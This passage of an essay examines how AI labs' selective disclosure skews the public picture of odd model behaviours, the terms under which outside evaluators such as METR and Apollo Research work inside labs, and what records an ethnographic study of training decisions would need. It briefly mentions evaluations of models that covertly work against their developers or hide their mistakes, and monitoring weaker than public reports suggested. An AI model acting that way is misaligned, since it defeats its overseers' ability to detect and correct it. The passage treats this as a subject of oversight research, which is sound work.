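Missing fieldwork leaves a blank, but selective disclosure can be actively misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labs' models show 1,000 odd behaviors and that a determined investigator with full access could trace 300 of them to particular decisions. The labs publish half of the traceable cases, because a case with a cause and a fix makes a good story. They publish 5% of the rest. Readers then see 150 traceable cases and 35 untraceable ones, and

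$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.15}{0.185} \approx 81\%.$$

The true share is 30%. Nobody has lied, and each of the 185 accounts may be perfectly accurate.

The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two publication rates, which is 10 in this example. If $t$ is the true share of traceable cases and $t'$ the share among published ones, then

$$\frac{t'}{1-t'} = 10 \times \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

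In practice, readers know only the published share, and they can't calculate the true share from it without knowing the ratio. A published share of 81% could reflect a true share of 81% if labs published both kinds equally often, or about 12% if the ratio were 30.

The bias could also favor untraceable errors, because people may keep quiet about an error that can be blamed on somebody, and researchers enjoy a puzzle. If labs published 10% of the traceable cases and 20% of the others, only about 18% of published cases would look traceable. Anthropic did report that it failed to find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so labs don't hide every case of this kind. Still, companies seem more likely to prefer announcing problems they have solved.

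This affects claims about how often something happens much more than claims that it can happen. OpenAI's account of the goblins shows that a lab can sometimes trace a behavior to a reward, and that would be true even if the company had a hundred unsolved cases it had not published. The account gives almost no idea of how many unsolved cases there are.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In late 2026 Anthropic let in six outsiders from METR, giving them equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

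A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects the terms of all four arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements in more detail.

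| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it can use | A limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, some researchers | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records | The first phase covers that one run |
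| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Selected tests, transcripts and a handful of models, for six weeks | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own tools for analyzing a model's internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask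 to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

An earlier METR review allows a rare comparison between what a lab tells the public and what it tells an evaluator. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR's team had employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither. Their best guess, like Anthropic's conclusion, was that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

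Something similar happened with the estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish the main conclusions of its separate assessment of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers.

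In both cases, the public version was a little more reassuring than the private one. The cases concern monitoring and speed, not the causes of odd behavior, so they can't supply the missing ratio in the example above. But they make it harder to assume that what a lab leaves out resembles what it publishes.

### Why evaluators don't replace ethnographers

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows that an evaluation can leave out how people made their decisions. An examiner wants to know whether the bank could fail, and can conclude that its loans are too risky without learning how the loan officers came to believe in them. Likewise, an evaluator can find that a model hides its mistakes and recommend against releasing it without learning who wrote the reward or why.

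An ethnographer would begin with routine decisions, most of which have nothing to do with risk. CarCorp's cutoff of 500 would not have interested a risk assessor until somebody complained about it. By then, people would have simplified their account of the decision and perhaps forgotten the alternatives.

The terms of access make the difference larger. Ethnographers rely on unscheduled conversations. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish a remark an engineer makes over lunch unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes the point in another way. The rule is sensible for a safety report, where a misunderstood remark could do damage. But Passi and Jackson could hardly have written their paper under this rule, because so much of the paper consists of what people said in meetings.

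Evaluators have the trained model at different stages and the means to test it, which ethnographers have nearly always lacked. Ethnographers can best observe the decisions that shape the training signal, while evaluators can best observe the behavior of the model that results. Apollo's plan to check whether training rewarded subversion comes closest to connecting the two, since it involves records of interventions as well as the behavior that followed, but it covers only one kind of behavior.

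Evaluators are also becoming more interested in how labs work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model isn't enough, partly because danger can also come from a company's procedures and norms, such as how it responds when a model does something worrying. Ethnographers study such norms and could join an evaluation team, although the lab would have to agree to let them publish on topics other than danger.

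### Studying people who can refuse

Anthropologists have had trouble getting access before. In *Up the Anthropologist* (1972), Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up", meaning to study people with power as well as people without it. She knew the usual objections that powerful people don't want to be studied, are busy, and are not all in one place. She answered that access had been difficult in many other places too, and that anthropologists shouldn't let their preference for living among their subjects decide whom they study. They could use interviews, memoirs and public documents instead.

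Researchers without access to frontier labs can use system cards, court filings, testimony to legislators and accounts from former employees. These sources can reveal what a company wanted, who had the power to decide and which arguments became serious enough to leave a record. They are less useful for studying small choices, such as the weight given to a formatting reward. Memoirs are unlikely to mention such details, and a former employee may remember a disagreement about the weight without remembering its value.

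Hugh Gusterson had a harder case because he had no security clearance when he studied the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, in the late 1980s. He lived in the town, took part in its social life and interviewed weapons scientists and the activists who opposed them. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he described how the laboratory made young physicists with varied politics comfortable designing bombs. Nuclear tests worked partly as rites of initiation, and secrecy rules limited what scientists could tell their families.

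Gusterson learned all this without seeing a warhead design. An ethnographer doing a similar study in San Francisco could learn how researchers who fear advanced AI come to feel at ease building it, and what they think they owe to users. That would help with the part of the specificity claim about the makers' views. But Gusterson could not have explained why a warhead had a particular shape. Similarly, knowing the researchers' social circles well would not help an ethnographer explain why a model prefers goblins to wizards.

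Seaver's own advice comes from *Algorithms as culture* (2017), which draws partly on his experience with companies that limited what he could see. Carrigan quotes the main tactics in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*. One is scavenging, which for Seaver meant combining off-the-record chats with press releases, patent applications, mailing lists and hackathons. Another is to remember that an engineer, a founder and a social media intern may each say something different in the company's name. Seaver also warns critics not to mistake programmers' jokes for their beliefs.

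His most useful tactic is to treat the barriers as part of the study. For example, OpenAI's list of approved employees is evidence of whom the company trusts to speak. Transluce says it will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A researcher could compare such lists across labs to learn what each lab considers valuable. The refusals would show that a company guards its training details closely, but the researcher still wouldn't know what those details are.

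Seaver also objects to audits that compare only a system's inputs and outputs. He argues that by treating the inside as unknowable, auditors help to keep it secret. This was a fair point about recommendation systems, because someone at the company could often explain the weights. For a frontier model, secrecy is only part of the difficulty. Even an ethnographer with access to the company's offices and internal messages would find that its researchers can't interpret most of what their own model has learned.

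### The records a decisive study would need

A study that could settle how far the specificity claim holds would need both the people and the model, and it would need records made before anybody knew how things turned out. The most important are:

- **A change history for every reward, verifier and data filter.** It should give the old version, the new one, the date and the person responsible. Engineers already keep this kind of history for code.
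- **The discussion around each change,** including the options people rejected. DeepNetwork kept little of this, whereas BigScience left some of its arguments on GitHub.
- **The results people had in front of them at the time,** such as trial runs and test scores. Without these, it is hard to tell a reason from a later justification.
- **Checkpoints and scored rollouts from before and after the change.** If a model made the decision, the study would also need its instructions and access to the same version of it.
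- **A log of odd behaviors, with an entry made as soon as somebody notices one,** before anyone looks for a cause.

Investigators could use the log to avoid the problem of selective publication by drawing 100 entries at random and trying to trace each one, whether or not it made a good story. If they succeeded with 30, the share of all entries they could trace would probably lie between about 21% and 39%. That range is wide, but it would be far more informative than any number of published successes.

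They would then have to check that the traces were real. For a few behaviors, the lab could return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain with one decision reversed, then separately with only the random seed changed. If the behavior varied as much between seeds as between decisions, the trace would be weak evidence that the decision caused the behavior. Repeating a whole frontier run would cost too much, so most tests would have to use smaller models or short stretches of training.

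The notes would allow a further test. One researcher could read the discussion up to a decision and, without seeing the resulting model, predict how its behavior should change. A second researcher would do the same using only the change history. If the first researcher's predictions were no better than the second's, the makers' reasons would explain the decision but add no information about the model's behavior.

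Labs already hold some of this material. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's assessors are entitled to see source code, checkpoints, training data and technical documentation where their work requires it. Internal discussions are harder to get, and they are what a company would least like a competitor to read. A lab that won't open the records of its current model could start with those of a retired model, though it would have to remove anything it still uses from them.
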